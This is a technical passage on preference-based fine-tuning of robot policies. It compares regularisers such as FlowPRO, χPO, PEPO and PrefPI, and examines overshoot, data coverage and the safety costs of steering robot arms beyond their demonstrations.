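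The complete regulariser makes the probability of every unlabelled action rise or fall by the same factor. The approximation groups these actions and depends only on their total probability, so a policy can move probability from the slow detour to the sharp wrist turn, both inside $\mathcal{H}$, without changing the loss. The regulariser also limits learning that the user wants. In this example, the preferred action's implicit reward settles just 0.76 above that of $\mathcal{H}$, however consistently the judge prefers that action.

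PRO can use good or bad labels on single actions instead of pairs. These labels are easier to collect on a robot that can't return to an earlier state. In Guo and colleagues' language-model tests, PRO performed about as well with 100 undesired responses for every desired one as it did with balanced labels.

### Does the hyper response matter in continuous spaces?

*FlowPRO* drops $\mathcal{H}$, the set of all actions other than $a^+$ and $a^-$, from the loss. In a continuous action space, those two exact actions have zero probability, so $\pi(\mathcal{H} \mid s)$ and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(\mathcal{H} \mid s)$ are both 1 and the implicit reward of $\mathcal{H}$ is zero. The penalty becomes $R(\hat r(a^+)) + R(\hat r(a^-))$.

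The algebra is correct, but the term vanishes because the probability outside the two recorded points is always 1, so the term is the same whether the policy makes level lifts or full-speed wrist turns. The remaining conditions apply to the density at those two points. A flexible policy could match the reference within a millimetre of each recorded action, put all its other probability on the wrist turn, and incur no extra penalty. Preventing this depends on the smoothness of the network, since the loss doesn't rule it out.

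A Gaussian policy is smooth enough for the conditions to work. Moving the mean 5 cm to the left did not change the DPO loss in an earlier example. With a Gaussian policy, the same move adds about 11 to the loss at $\beta = 1$, but only 0.37 at $\beta = 0.1$, if both implicit rewards were near zero before the move. In the common test, the mean stops 1.85 cm beyond the preferred path at $\beta = 0.1$ and about 0.6 cm beyond it at $\beta = 1$.

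For a flow policy, the penalty stops runaway errors but doesn't insist on fitting the preferred action. The earlier example, with a reference error of 0.10 on both actions and $\beta = 3.5$, shows this. *FlowPRO* weights the DPO loss and regulariser together by one third and the imitation error by one:

| Policy | Error on preferred | Error on rejected | DPO | DPO + regulariser | Full *FlowPRO* loss |
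|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.69 | 2.08 | 0.79 |
| Perfect on the preferred action only | 0 | 0.10 | 0.61 | 2.00 | 0.67 |
| Worse on both actions | 0.20 | 1.10 | 0.19 | 1.92 | 0.84 |
| Best possible with the regulariser | 0 | 0.68 | 0.27 | 1.78 | 0.59 |

With the regulariser, training stops increasing the rejected action's error at 0.68. Rho and colleagues' cap did this more abruptly. But a policy that got worse at both actions still has a lower regularised loss than one that learned the preferred action perfectly and kept the same error on the rejected one. Adding an imitation term gives the second policy the lower loss. This agrees with the robot ablation, in which the policy did best with both the regulariser and imitation.

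In demonstrations, the same action serves as both preferred and rejected. On this data, the regulariser counteracts imitation once the policy fits an action better than the reference does. With these coefficients, it can cancel at most 58% of the imitation gradient, so the policy still learns the demonstrations, but more slowly.

### Making rare actions more expensive

Huang and colleagues argue that the KL penalty is too weak even when it covers every action. Its price depends on the logarithm of $z = \pi(a \mid s)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)$, so a modest error in the reward can make a very rare action common. Chi-squared preference optimization ($\chi$PO) adds the ratio itself:

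$$\phi(z) = z + \log z,$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\chi\text{PO}} = -\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\Big(\text{clip}_{2R}\big[\beta\phi(z^+) - \beta\phi(z^-)\big]\Big)\Big].$$

Here $z^+$ and $z^-$ are the ratios for the preferred and rejected actions, true rewards lie between 0 and $R$, and the clip limits the difference to the range $[-2R, 2R]$. The formula follows from the DPO derivation if the objective includes both the KL penalty and a chi-squared penalty (the average of $z$ under the policy).

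In the earlier example, the sweep started with a probability of one in a million, but an overestimated reward made it nine times as probable as the level lift under the exact KL-penalised optimum. With the combined penalty, its probability rises to only about 15 in a million.

The guarantee compares the trained policy with any other policy $\pi^*$ that the user might have wanted. The number of pairs needed to come close to it grows with

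$$C = \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi^*}\left[\frac{\pi^*(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)}\right],$$

averaged over states. Theorists call this single-policy concentrability. The data must cover what the desired policy does, but not every possible action, as DPO's guarantee requires. With reference probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, $C$ is 2 for a policy that always lifts the cup level and 10 for one that always sweeps. This is pessimism in the sense used in offline reinforcement learning, without a separate estimate of uncertainty.

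For robots, even single-policy coverage can be hard to achieve. If a Gaussian policy of width $h$ moves its mean by a distance $m$, $C$ equals $e^{m^2/h^2}$. Shifting each of the 56 numbers in an eight-step chunk by half a width makes $C$ about 1.2 million, and shifting each by a whole width makes it about $2\times10^{24}$. The guarantee also assumes that both actions in each pair come from the reference policy, which is not the case when one of them is an operator's correction.

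In the Gaussian test, $\chi$PO hardly helps. Once the mean is far from both recorded actions, their ratios are close to zero and only the logarithms matter. If 90% of votes go to the outer path and $R$ is large enough to allow that split, the mean settles about 44 cm from the reference at $\beta = 0.1$, as it does under DPO. If votes are unanimous and $R = 1$, clipping stops the mean after about 40 cm.

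This doesn't contradict the theorem, because rewards between 0 and 1 would produce at most 73% agreement, and the theory requires a policy class that can represent the optimum, which a Gaussian of fixed width generally can't. The result does show that the loss still depends only on recorded actions. Under the new formula, a policy that raises the probability of the sweep from one in a million to 80% implies a reward of about 80,000 for it. Clipping the recorded pairs doesn't rule out that policy, though limiting the implied rewards of all actions would.

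### Taking the most cautious of several policies

PEPO, a method from February 2026, aims for similar protection without assuming that the reference policy generated the data. Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, split the pairs into $L$ separate sets and train one DPO-like policy $\pi^\ell$ on each. The combined policy is

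$$\pi_{\text{out}}(a \mid s) \propto \min_{\ell}\ \pi^\ell(a \mid s)\,e^{-\zeta^\ell(s)},$$

where $\zeta^\ell$ is the average log-ratio to the reference over recorded actions that policy $\ell$ did not train on. This correction puts the policies on a common scale. An action stays probable only if every policy rates it highly, so an action that one policy favours by accident loses most of its probability. Each policy's training loss also has a positive shift inside the sigmoid, which reduces the pressure to widen the gap between the paired actions.

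Training policies on separate subsets of the data and using the smallest implicit reward among them helps to the extent that the policies disagree. In the Gaussian test, each policy's implicit reward is a straight line in the distance from the bottle. After the correction, all the lines cross zero at the average recorded path, and beyond it the policy that moved least gives the smallest reward. If three policies have moved 40, 44 and 48 cm, the combined policy is centred at 40 cm. Splitting the data can't reveal an error that every subset produces, such as extrapolation along a shared feature.

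Barla and colleagues compare PEPO with DPO and $\chi$PO in a problem with three actions. The middle action has a mean reward of 1.5, and the other two have a mean reward of 1. The middle action is drawn 93% of the time in the data. When the reference policy has the same action probabilities as the data, PEPO and $\chi$PO outperform DPO, which sometimes overestimates the reward of a rarely sampled action.

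In the other version, the data stay the same, but the reference policy chooses the third action 99.95% of the time and the best one 0.025% of the time. PEPO still finds the best action once it has enough pairs. DPO can fail for the same reason as before. Despite the plentiful data, $\chi$PO treats the best action as uncertain because the reference policy rarely takes it.

With $\beta = 0.001$, if the true rewards are the mean rewards, the exact optimum under $\chi$PO's penalty chooses the best action only about 12% of the time. More data would not raise that figure at this $\beta$. The same difficulty arises when a human operator corrects the policy with a movement that the reference policy would hardly ever make, because the penalty that blocks a dangerous unseen action also blocks the correction.

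PEPO's guarantee depends on the same kind of single-policy coverage, measured against the actual data distribution, but it covers only finite sets of states and actions. For $|\mathcal{S}|$ states, $|\mathcal{A}|$ actions and a failure probability $\delta$, the theorem asks for

$$L = \left\lceil \tfrac72 \log\big(|\mathcal{S}|\,|\mathcal{A}|^2/\delta\big)\right\rceil$$

policies, and its error bound grows with $|\mathcal{A}|$. With $10^{135}$ possible chunks, that means about 2,200 policies even for a single state, and far more pairs than anyone could collect.

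In language-model tests, two or three policies were enough to prevent DPO's decline after the first few passes through the data. PEPO won 76.1% of comparisons against the starting model with Llama and 87.2% with Mistral, compared with 70.7% and 82.8% for $\chi$PO and 69.7% and 72.4% for DPO with imitation. Because different language models had written the responses, this test also favoured a method that doesn't rely on the reference policy.

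The policies need little extra memory because they share one network and differ only in small add-on modules. Running them takes longer. Three policies that each take 0.3 seconds would need 0.9 seconds per action chunk if they ran one after another. Exact sampling also takes longer when the policies disagree, and Barla and colleagues suggest using that delay as a reason to abstain. Larger ensembles leave fewer preference pairs for each policy. An ensemble is also not a single trained network, so it can't easily serve as the reference for another round of training.

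### Which guarantees have been tested on control tasks?

| Change | What its theory promises | Tests on control tasks |
|---|---|---|
| CPL with $\lambda < 1$ | Between equal CPL losses, a lower loss where recorded actions are more probable | Simulated manipulation, walking and hopping |
| DPO + imitation | Single-policy coverage is enough, under a convexity assumption | A real two-armed robot in *FlowPRO* |
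| Proximal regulariser | The complete version fixes the ratios among unlabelled actions | The same robot, without the hyper response |
| $\chi$PO | Single-policy coverage is enough if the reference generated the pairs | Barla and colleagues used bandits and language models |
| PEPO | The same without that condition, for finite sets | Barla and colleagues used bandits and language models |

Even the control experiments don't test the theoretical guarantees. The proof for CPL concerns the probability of recorded actions, but the experiments measured success. *FlowPRO* provides evidence that its regulariser is useful in practice, but Guo and colleagues proved their guarantee for the complete version.

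### Raising β or restricting the action set

A larger $\beta$ takes no extra work to implement. With mixed votes, it makes the Gaussian mean stop after a smaller shift, as derived earlier. With unanimous votes, the mean still has no stopping point, but training slows sooner. The gradient falls to 1% of its maximum after a shift of about 92 cm at $\beta = 0.1$ and about 9 cm at $\beta = 1$. In *FlowPRO*, plain DPO collapsed even with $\beta = 3.5$.

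A larger $\beta$ also shrinks useful changes. In the cup example, the exact optimal policy under the KL penalty lifts the cup level 88% of the time at $\beta = 0.5$ but only 55% of the time at $\beta = 5$. A value large enough to prevent overshoot may leave the robot's behaviour almost unchanged.

Restricting the robot to an allowed set of actions prevents it from executing unseen actions outside that set, even if training has gone wrong. The set might contain actions with $\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s) > \epsilon$ or those within a fixed distance of a recorded action. However, the restriction doesn't undo the shift in the policy. If the policy's mean is 44 cm out and software clips it to 1 cm from the reference mean, nearly every command is at the limit, so the arm takes the widest path allowed whether or not that path is best.

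A milder version draws several actions from the reference policy and executes the one with the highest implicit reward. In the Gaussian test, this is always the draw farthest in the direction that training moved the mean, however far the mean moved. With ten draws, the chosen action is on average 1.54 cm from the reference mean, about 1.3 cm beyond the preferred path. With a hundred draws, the average distance from the reference mean is about 2.5 cm.

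Both versions also exclude good actions that the reference policy would not take, including many human corrections. Adding those corrections to the allowed set requires a distance threshold, which is hard to define because it involves comparing centimetres with degrees and one camera image with another. An allowed action can still be wrong for the task, because the reference policy itself makes mistakes, such as dropping objects.

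### Collecting new pairs from the current policy

New pairs can correct an overshoot because the judge compares actions that the policy has started to produce. The earlier judge prefers a wider berth only up to 10 cm, and a fixed dataset couldn't make the policy stop there. New pairs drawn from the current policy can, because they push it to widen its berth when it is below 10 cm and narrow it when it is above.

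The rounds have to be short, though. If each round replaces the reference policy, uses only new pairs and trains to convergence with 90% agreement, the mean moves 4.4 cm per round at $\beta = 1$. Starting at zero, it moves to 4.4, 8.8 and 13.2 cm, then back to 8.8 cm. At $\beta = 0.1$, it jumps to 44 cm and then back to zero. Zhu and colleagues found that DPO failed to improve over repeated rounds, so fresh data alone don't ensure progress.

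In *FlowPRO*, operators collected between 90 and 161 pairs of trajectories per task over three rounds, on top of 298 to 773 original demonstrations. Huang and colleagues write that, for language models, collecting new judgments during training reduces overoptimisation but is often too expensive.

A robot arm may also have to perform an unseen action before anyone can reject it, which can cause a collision or a spill. Using a simulator or previewing the planned path avoids this, provided it shows the contact or spill that makes the action bad. Operators who intervene only when they expect a failure will also miss some shifts in the policy's actions. If the arm passes the bottle 4 cm too wide and nobody's hand is there, the attempt succeeds and produces no new preference pair.

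## When is acting beyond the data what the user wants?

Training that keeps a policy close to its data also prevents it from learning movements that the data lack, even when the user would prefer them. Demonstrations show what an operator managed to do with the available controls, but a user may want the robot to move faster, higher or along a different path, which requires unseen actions.

People can't always demonstrate what they want. Basu, Yang and colleagues recorded 15 students driving in a simulator (*Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?*, 2018). Later the students rode in simulated cars with four driving styles: aggressive, defensive, another participant's and, without their knowledge, their own. They tended to prefer a more defensive style than their own, although they believed they were choosing their own. The sample is small, but the study shows that people who want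 something outside the data don't always want something riskier.

The most common complaint about robot arms is that they are slow. Operators steer them slowly, and policies trained on the recordings move slowly too. *SAIL* (Arachchige, Chen and colleagues, 2025) sped up a learned policy's commands and slowed down only for delicate steps such as grasping. The robots worked up to 3.2 times as fast as the demonstrations. Playing the commands back faster was not enough, because at higher speed the arm follows them less accurately and drifts into states that the data don't cover. Still, a user who only wants the same path at a higher speed may not need preference training.

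Robots can also learn new movements by practising. In *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?* (2025), a policy trained by imitation stayed near the demonstrated paths, while one trained with reinforcement learning covered a wider workspace and learned to recover from failed grasps. In *π\*0.6* (2025), Amin, Aniceto and colleagues let physical robots practise folding laundry and making espresso while people marked each attempt as a success or failure. On some of the hardest tasks, the robots completed more than twice as many jobs per hour and failed about half as often.

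### How PrefPI works

Rho and colleagues designed PrefPI for movements outside the starting policy's effective support, which are unlikely to appear in the first batch of attempts. Each round in their simulated experiments has five steps:

1. The robot attempts the task 40 times with its current policy.
2. The user, or a score that stands in for the user, ranks the successful attempts. The top 40% join a preferred set, which holds the 40 most recent episodes.
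3. Training updates one network with two branches. The unconditioned branch receives the ordinary instruction and imitates successful attempts from all rounds. The conditioned branch receives the same instruction with a marker in front and imitates only the preferred set.
4. When the robot acts, it runs both branches and exaggerates the difference between them.
5. The resulting policy makes the next 40 attempts.

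The fourth step is classifier-free guidance, a technique from image generation. If $v_\varnothing$ and $v_1$ are the velocities from the unconditioned and conditioned branches, the robot follows

$$v = v_\varnothing + w\,(v_1 - v_\varnothing).$$

The policy imitates all successful attempts when $w=0$ and only the preferred ones when $w=1$. Rho and colleagues set $w=5$, which pushes the policy past the preferred attempts in the direction that distinguishes them from the rest.

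If the two branches produce Gaussian actions of equal width, and the preferred attempts carry an object 1 cm higher than the average success, guidance with $w=5$ shifts the target height to 5 cm above that average. Plain DPO with unanimous votes puts no such limit on the shift.

### What the monotonicity result assumes

Rho and colleagues prove that, under ideal conditions, stronger guidance can't make the user worse off on average. Let the user rank attempts by a hidden utility $U(\tau)$, and let $g_k(u)$ be the chance that an attempt of utility $u$ enters the preferred set in round $k$. A better attempt never has a lower chance, so $g_k$ never decreases. If $p_k$ is the current policy's distribution over trajectories, ideal guidance produces

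$$\tilde p_{k,w}(\tau) \propto p_k(\tau)\,g_k(U(\tau))^w.$$

Differentiating the average utility gives

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial w}\,\mathbb{E}_{\tilde p_{k,w}}[U] = \mathrm{Cov}\big(U,\ \log g_k(U)\big) \ge 0,$$

because two non-decreasing functions of the same quantity can't have a negative covariance.

The proof assumes that the unconditioned branch exactly reproduces the current policy, that the conditioned branch exactly reproduces the distribution of selected attempts, and that guidance samples from the formula above. It covers only the utility behind the ranking, so if the user ranks by height alone, average utility can rise while the robot drops more objects.

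The working algorithm departs from these assumptions. Rho and colleagues acknowledge that the unconditioned branch learns from all past successes instead of the current policy, and that this preserves variety. The preferred set mixes selections from several rounds and excludes failed attempts. Guidance acts on each step of generating an action chunk rather than on whole trajectories.

The assumption about sampling is wrong even for perfectly trained branches. A flow or diffusion model generates an action through a series of noisy versions, and reweighting a distribution before adding noise gives a different result from reweighting it afterwards. Chidambaram, Gatmiry and colleagues (2024), in *What does guidance do?*, studied two classes of data that don't overlap. In this case the ideal formula gives the same distribution at every positive $w$, but actual guided samples crowd towards the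 edge of the chosen class, on the side away from the other class. The paper also shows that for any level of error in the learned model, however small, there is a case where strong enough guidance carries most samples outside the data. The result also depends on the sampling algorithm. *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance* (2026) cites a finding by Bradley and Nakkiran that two common samplers produce different guided distributions, neither of which matches the formula.

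*Diffusion Guidance Is a Controllable Policy Improvement Operator* (Frans, Park and colleagues, 2025) supplied the theory that PrefPI extends and reported the same discrepancy. In theory, $w$ should have made no difference when actions were labelled only as good or bad, but raising it often improved performance until the policy broke down. Amin and colleagues, who use a related method, normally use the equivalent of $w=1$ and warn that large weights can push actions to the corners of the distribution and make the robot's behaviour aggressive.

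### How far the policies moved

Rho and colleagues steered a model controlling a physical arm, which had to pick up a red cube and place it on a plate. The pretrained model never succeeded at this task, so they first fine-tuned it on 100 demonstrations. They also steered the same kind of model in simulation. The steering used no demonstrations of the desired movements in either case.

| Setting | Preference | Change | Attempts |
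|---|---|---|---|
| Physical arm | Carry the cube higher | 10.7 to 19.8 cm | 150 |
| Physical arm | Finish sooner | 19.8 to 10.8 seconds | 150 |
| Physical arm | Throw the cube farther | About 4.5 times the distance | About 420 |
| Simulation | Lift a bowl higher | 65% higher | 320 |
| Simulation | Push a plate farther | 106% farther | 200 |
| Simulation | Finish sooner (three tasks) | 25% to 38% faster | 400 per task |

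The paper's introduction gives larger shifts, from about 15 to 37 cm for the bowl and from 4 to 12 cm for the plate. These are increases of roughly 147% and 200%, so they may come from longer runs or individual trajectories.

The starting policy might occasionally have reached the cube's new height of 19.8 cm. Heights under that policy had a standard deviation of 27.2% of their mean, so 19.8 cm is about 3.1 standard deviations above the mean. If the heights followed a normal distribution, about one attempt in a thousand would have reached it. Three further rounds added only another 0.6 cm.

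The bowl moved much further relative to the initial variation. Its 65% rise is about 9.6 standard deviations, which a normal distribution would exceed less than once in $10^{21}$ attempts. The ideal formula can't explain this, because with 16 preferred attempts out of 40 and $w=5$, it can raise the density of any trajectory by a factor of at most about 3.2 per round, or about 11,000 over eight rounds. Most of the movement must therefore have come from how the network generalises and from guidance overshooting the preferred attempts. PrefPI probably benefits from the same departure from theory that Chidambaram and colleagues describe as a source of distorted samples.

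### Comparison with DPO and other methods

Rho and colleagues compared five methods on three simulated tasks, with the same number of preference labels and fresh attempts in every round. Of the five, PrefPI shifted behaviour the most when the preference was to finish sooner or to drop a can farther to one side. The capped DPO baseline shifted behaviour less than PrefPI did on all three tasks.

Simply imitating the preferred attempts in each round hardly changed the behaviour, probably because each round also made the attempts less varied. If each round fits a Gaussian to the top 40% of the last batch, the mean rises by 0.97 standard deviations, but the standard deviation shrinks to 56% of its former value. Each rise is therefore smaller than the last, and the total rise can't exceed about 2.2 of the original standard deviations, however many rounds are run.

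This limit mattered much less when the starting policy already showed the desired behaviour. Rho and colleagues tested starting policies that succeeded about half the time, and marked successful attempts as preferred over failed ones. Plain imitation slightly outperformed PrefPI on two of the three tasks. Guidance is therefore most useful when the policy needs to act beyond the data, and a user who only wants existing movements to be more reliable may not need it.

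In the third steering task, LiftDetour, the preferred behavior was a wider detour on the way to an object. FDPP, which learns a reward model and then uses reinforcement learning, took a wider detour and succeeded more often than PrefPI. But FDPP used about twice as many attempts, and it barely improved speed on the can-moving task.

### What steering costs

On LiftDetour, PrefPI's success rate fell to roughly 30%. In the simulated tasks with the larger model, success usually stayed above 90% in the early rounds, which produced about half of the total shift. With more aggressive steering, Rho and colleagues report a "20%–30% decrease" in success. They don't specify which kind of decrease they mean, but a drop from 90% would leave 60% to 70% if it is in percentage points and 63% to 72% if it is relative. On the physical arm, success stayed above 90% in most rounds.

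Some tasks may have suffered more than others because of how much the starting policy's attempts varied. In 250 attempts at LiftDetour, the starting policy's average detour was 1.90 cm, with a standard deviation of only 0.022 cm. The preferred attempts were therefore almost identical to the others, so guidance had little reliable difference to amplify.

Rho and colleagues tested this explanation by training two starting policies on 100 synthetic demonstrations each. Both sets had the bowl travel at an average height of 15 cm, but one ranged from 12.5 to 17.5 cm and the other only from 14 to 16 cm. After steering, the results averaged over three runs were:

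| Demonstrated heights | Height reached | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 12.5–17.5 cm | About 24 cm | Above 85% |
| 14–16 cm | About 20 cm | About 50% |

The first policy went about 6.5 cm beyond its highest demonstration, compared with 4 cm for the second, and still succeeded more often, so its higher starting point doesn't fully explain its advantage. Demonstrations therefore don't have to include the movement a user will want, but it helps if they vary in the direction of that movement. This result comes from one task with synthetic demonstrations, and the paper doesn't establish whether variety along one dimension also helps with others, such as speed.

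### Judged and unjudged extrapolation

PrefPI and an offline preference loss both move a policy onto unseen actions. With PrefPI, the robot tries the new movements and the user ranks them before the next update. On the physical arm, the cube rose by an average of 3 cm per round, so each batch tested a modest change. An offline loss can move a policy just as far without anyone judging the new actions.

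The comparison with DPO doesn't measure how much this difference matters, because the DPO baseline also received fresh judgments every round. The reason to judge each step is the information it provides, but the training method still has to use that information well.

None of PrefPI's tests required the policy to stop or turn back. Every preference rewarded more of a single quantity, such as speed, height or distance. Suppose a user wants the cube carried at 13 cm. The first batch averages 10 cm, the preferred attempts average 11 cm, and guidance raises the next batch to 15 cm, past the target. The user then picks lower attempts, averaging 14 cm. These are below the current policy's average, so guidance should push the carry height down. But the unconditioned branch was trained on both batches, which together average 12.5 cm, so the difference between the new selection and that branch still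 pushes the height up. The stored preferred set would cancel this push in the example, because it also includes the earlier selection at 11 cm, which brings its average to 12.5 cm. No one has tested whether PrefPI settles at an intermediate target.

A ranking also reflects only what the user considers or the score measures. In the simulated bowl task, successful attempts were scored by the maximum height of the bowl while the robot held it. A successful attempt that swung the bowl close to someone's face would have ranked highly if it reached the greatest height.

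Trying new movements on hardware is risky even when they are judged promptly, because runtime safeguards catch only some dangerous movements. At a 90% success rate, 150 attempts include 15 failures. At LiftDetour's 30%, a round of 50 attempts would include 35 failures. Rho and colleagues laid a towel where the thrown cube would land, which is enough for a small cube but not for a full cup.

Higher speed adds to the risk. *Does Imitation Learning Preserve Temporal Robustness in Dexterous Manipulation?* (2026) points out that changing a task's speed alters accelerations and the brief forces at contact, and can determine whether the task succeeds. If the arm follows the same path in 10.8 seconds instead of 19.8, it moves 1.83 times as fast on average. Under the earlier spring model of contact, the peak force of a collision rises by the same factor.
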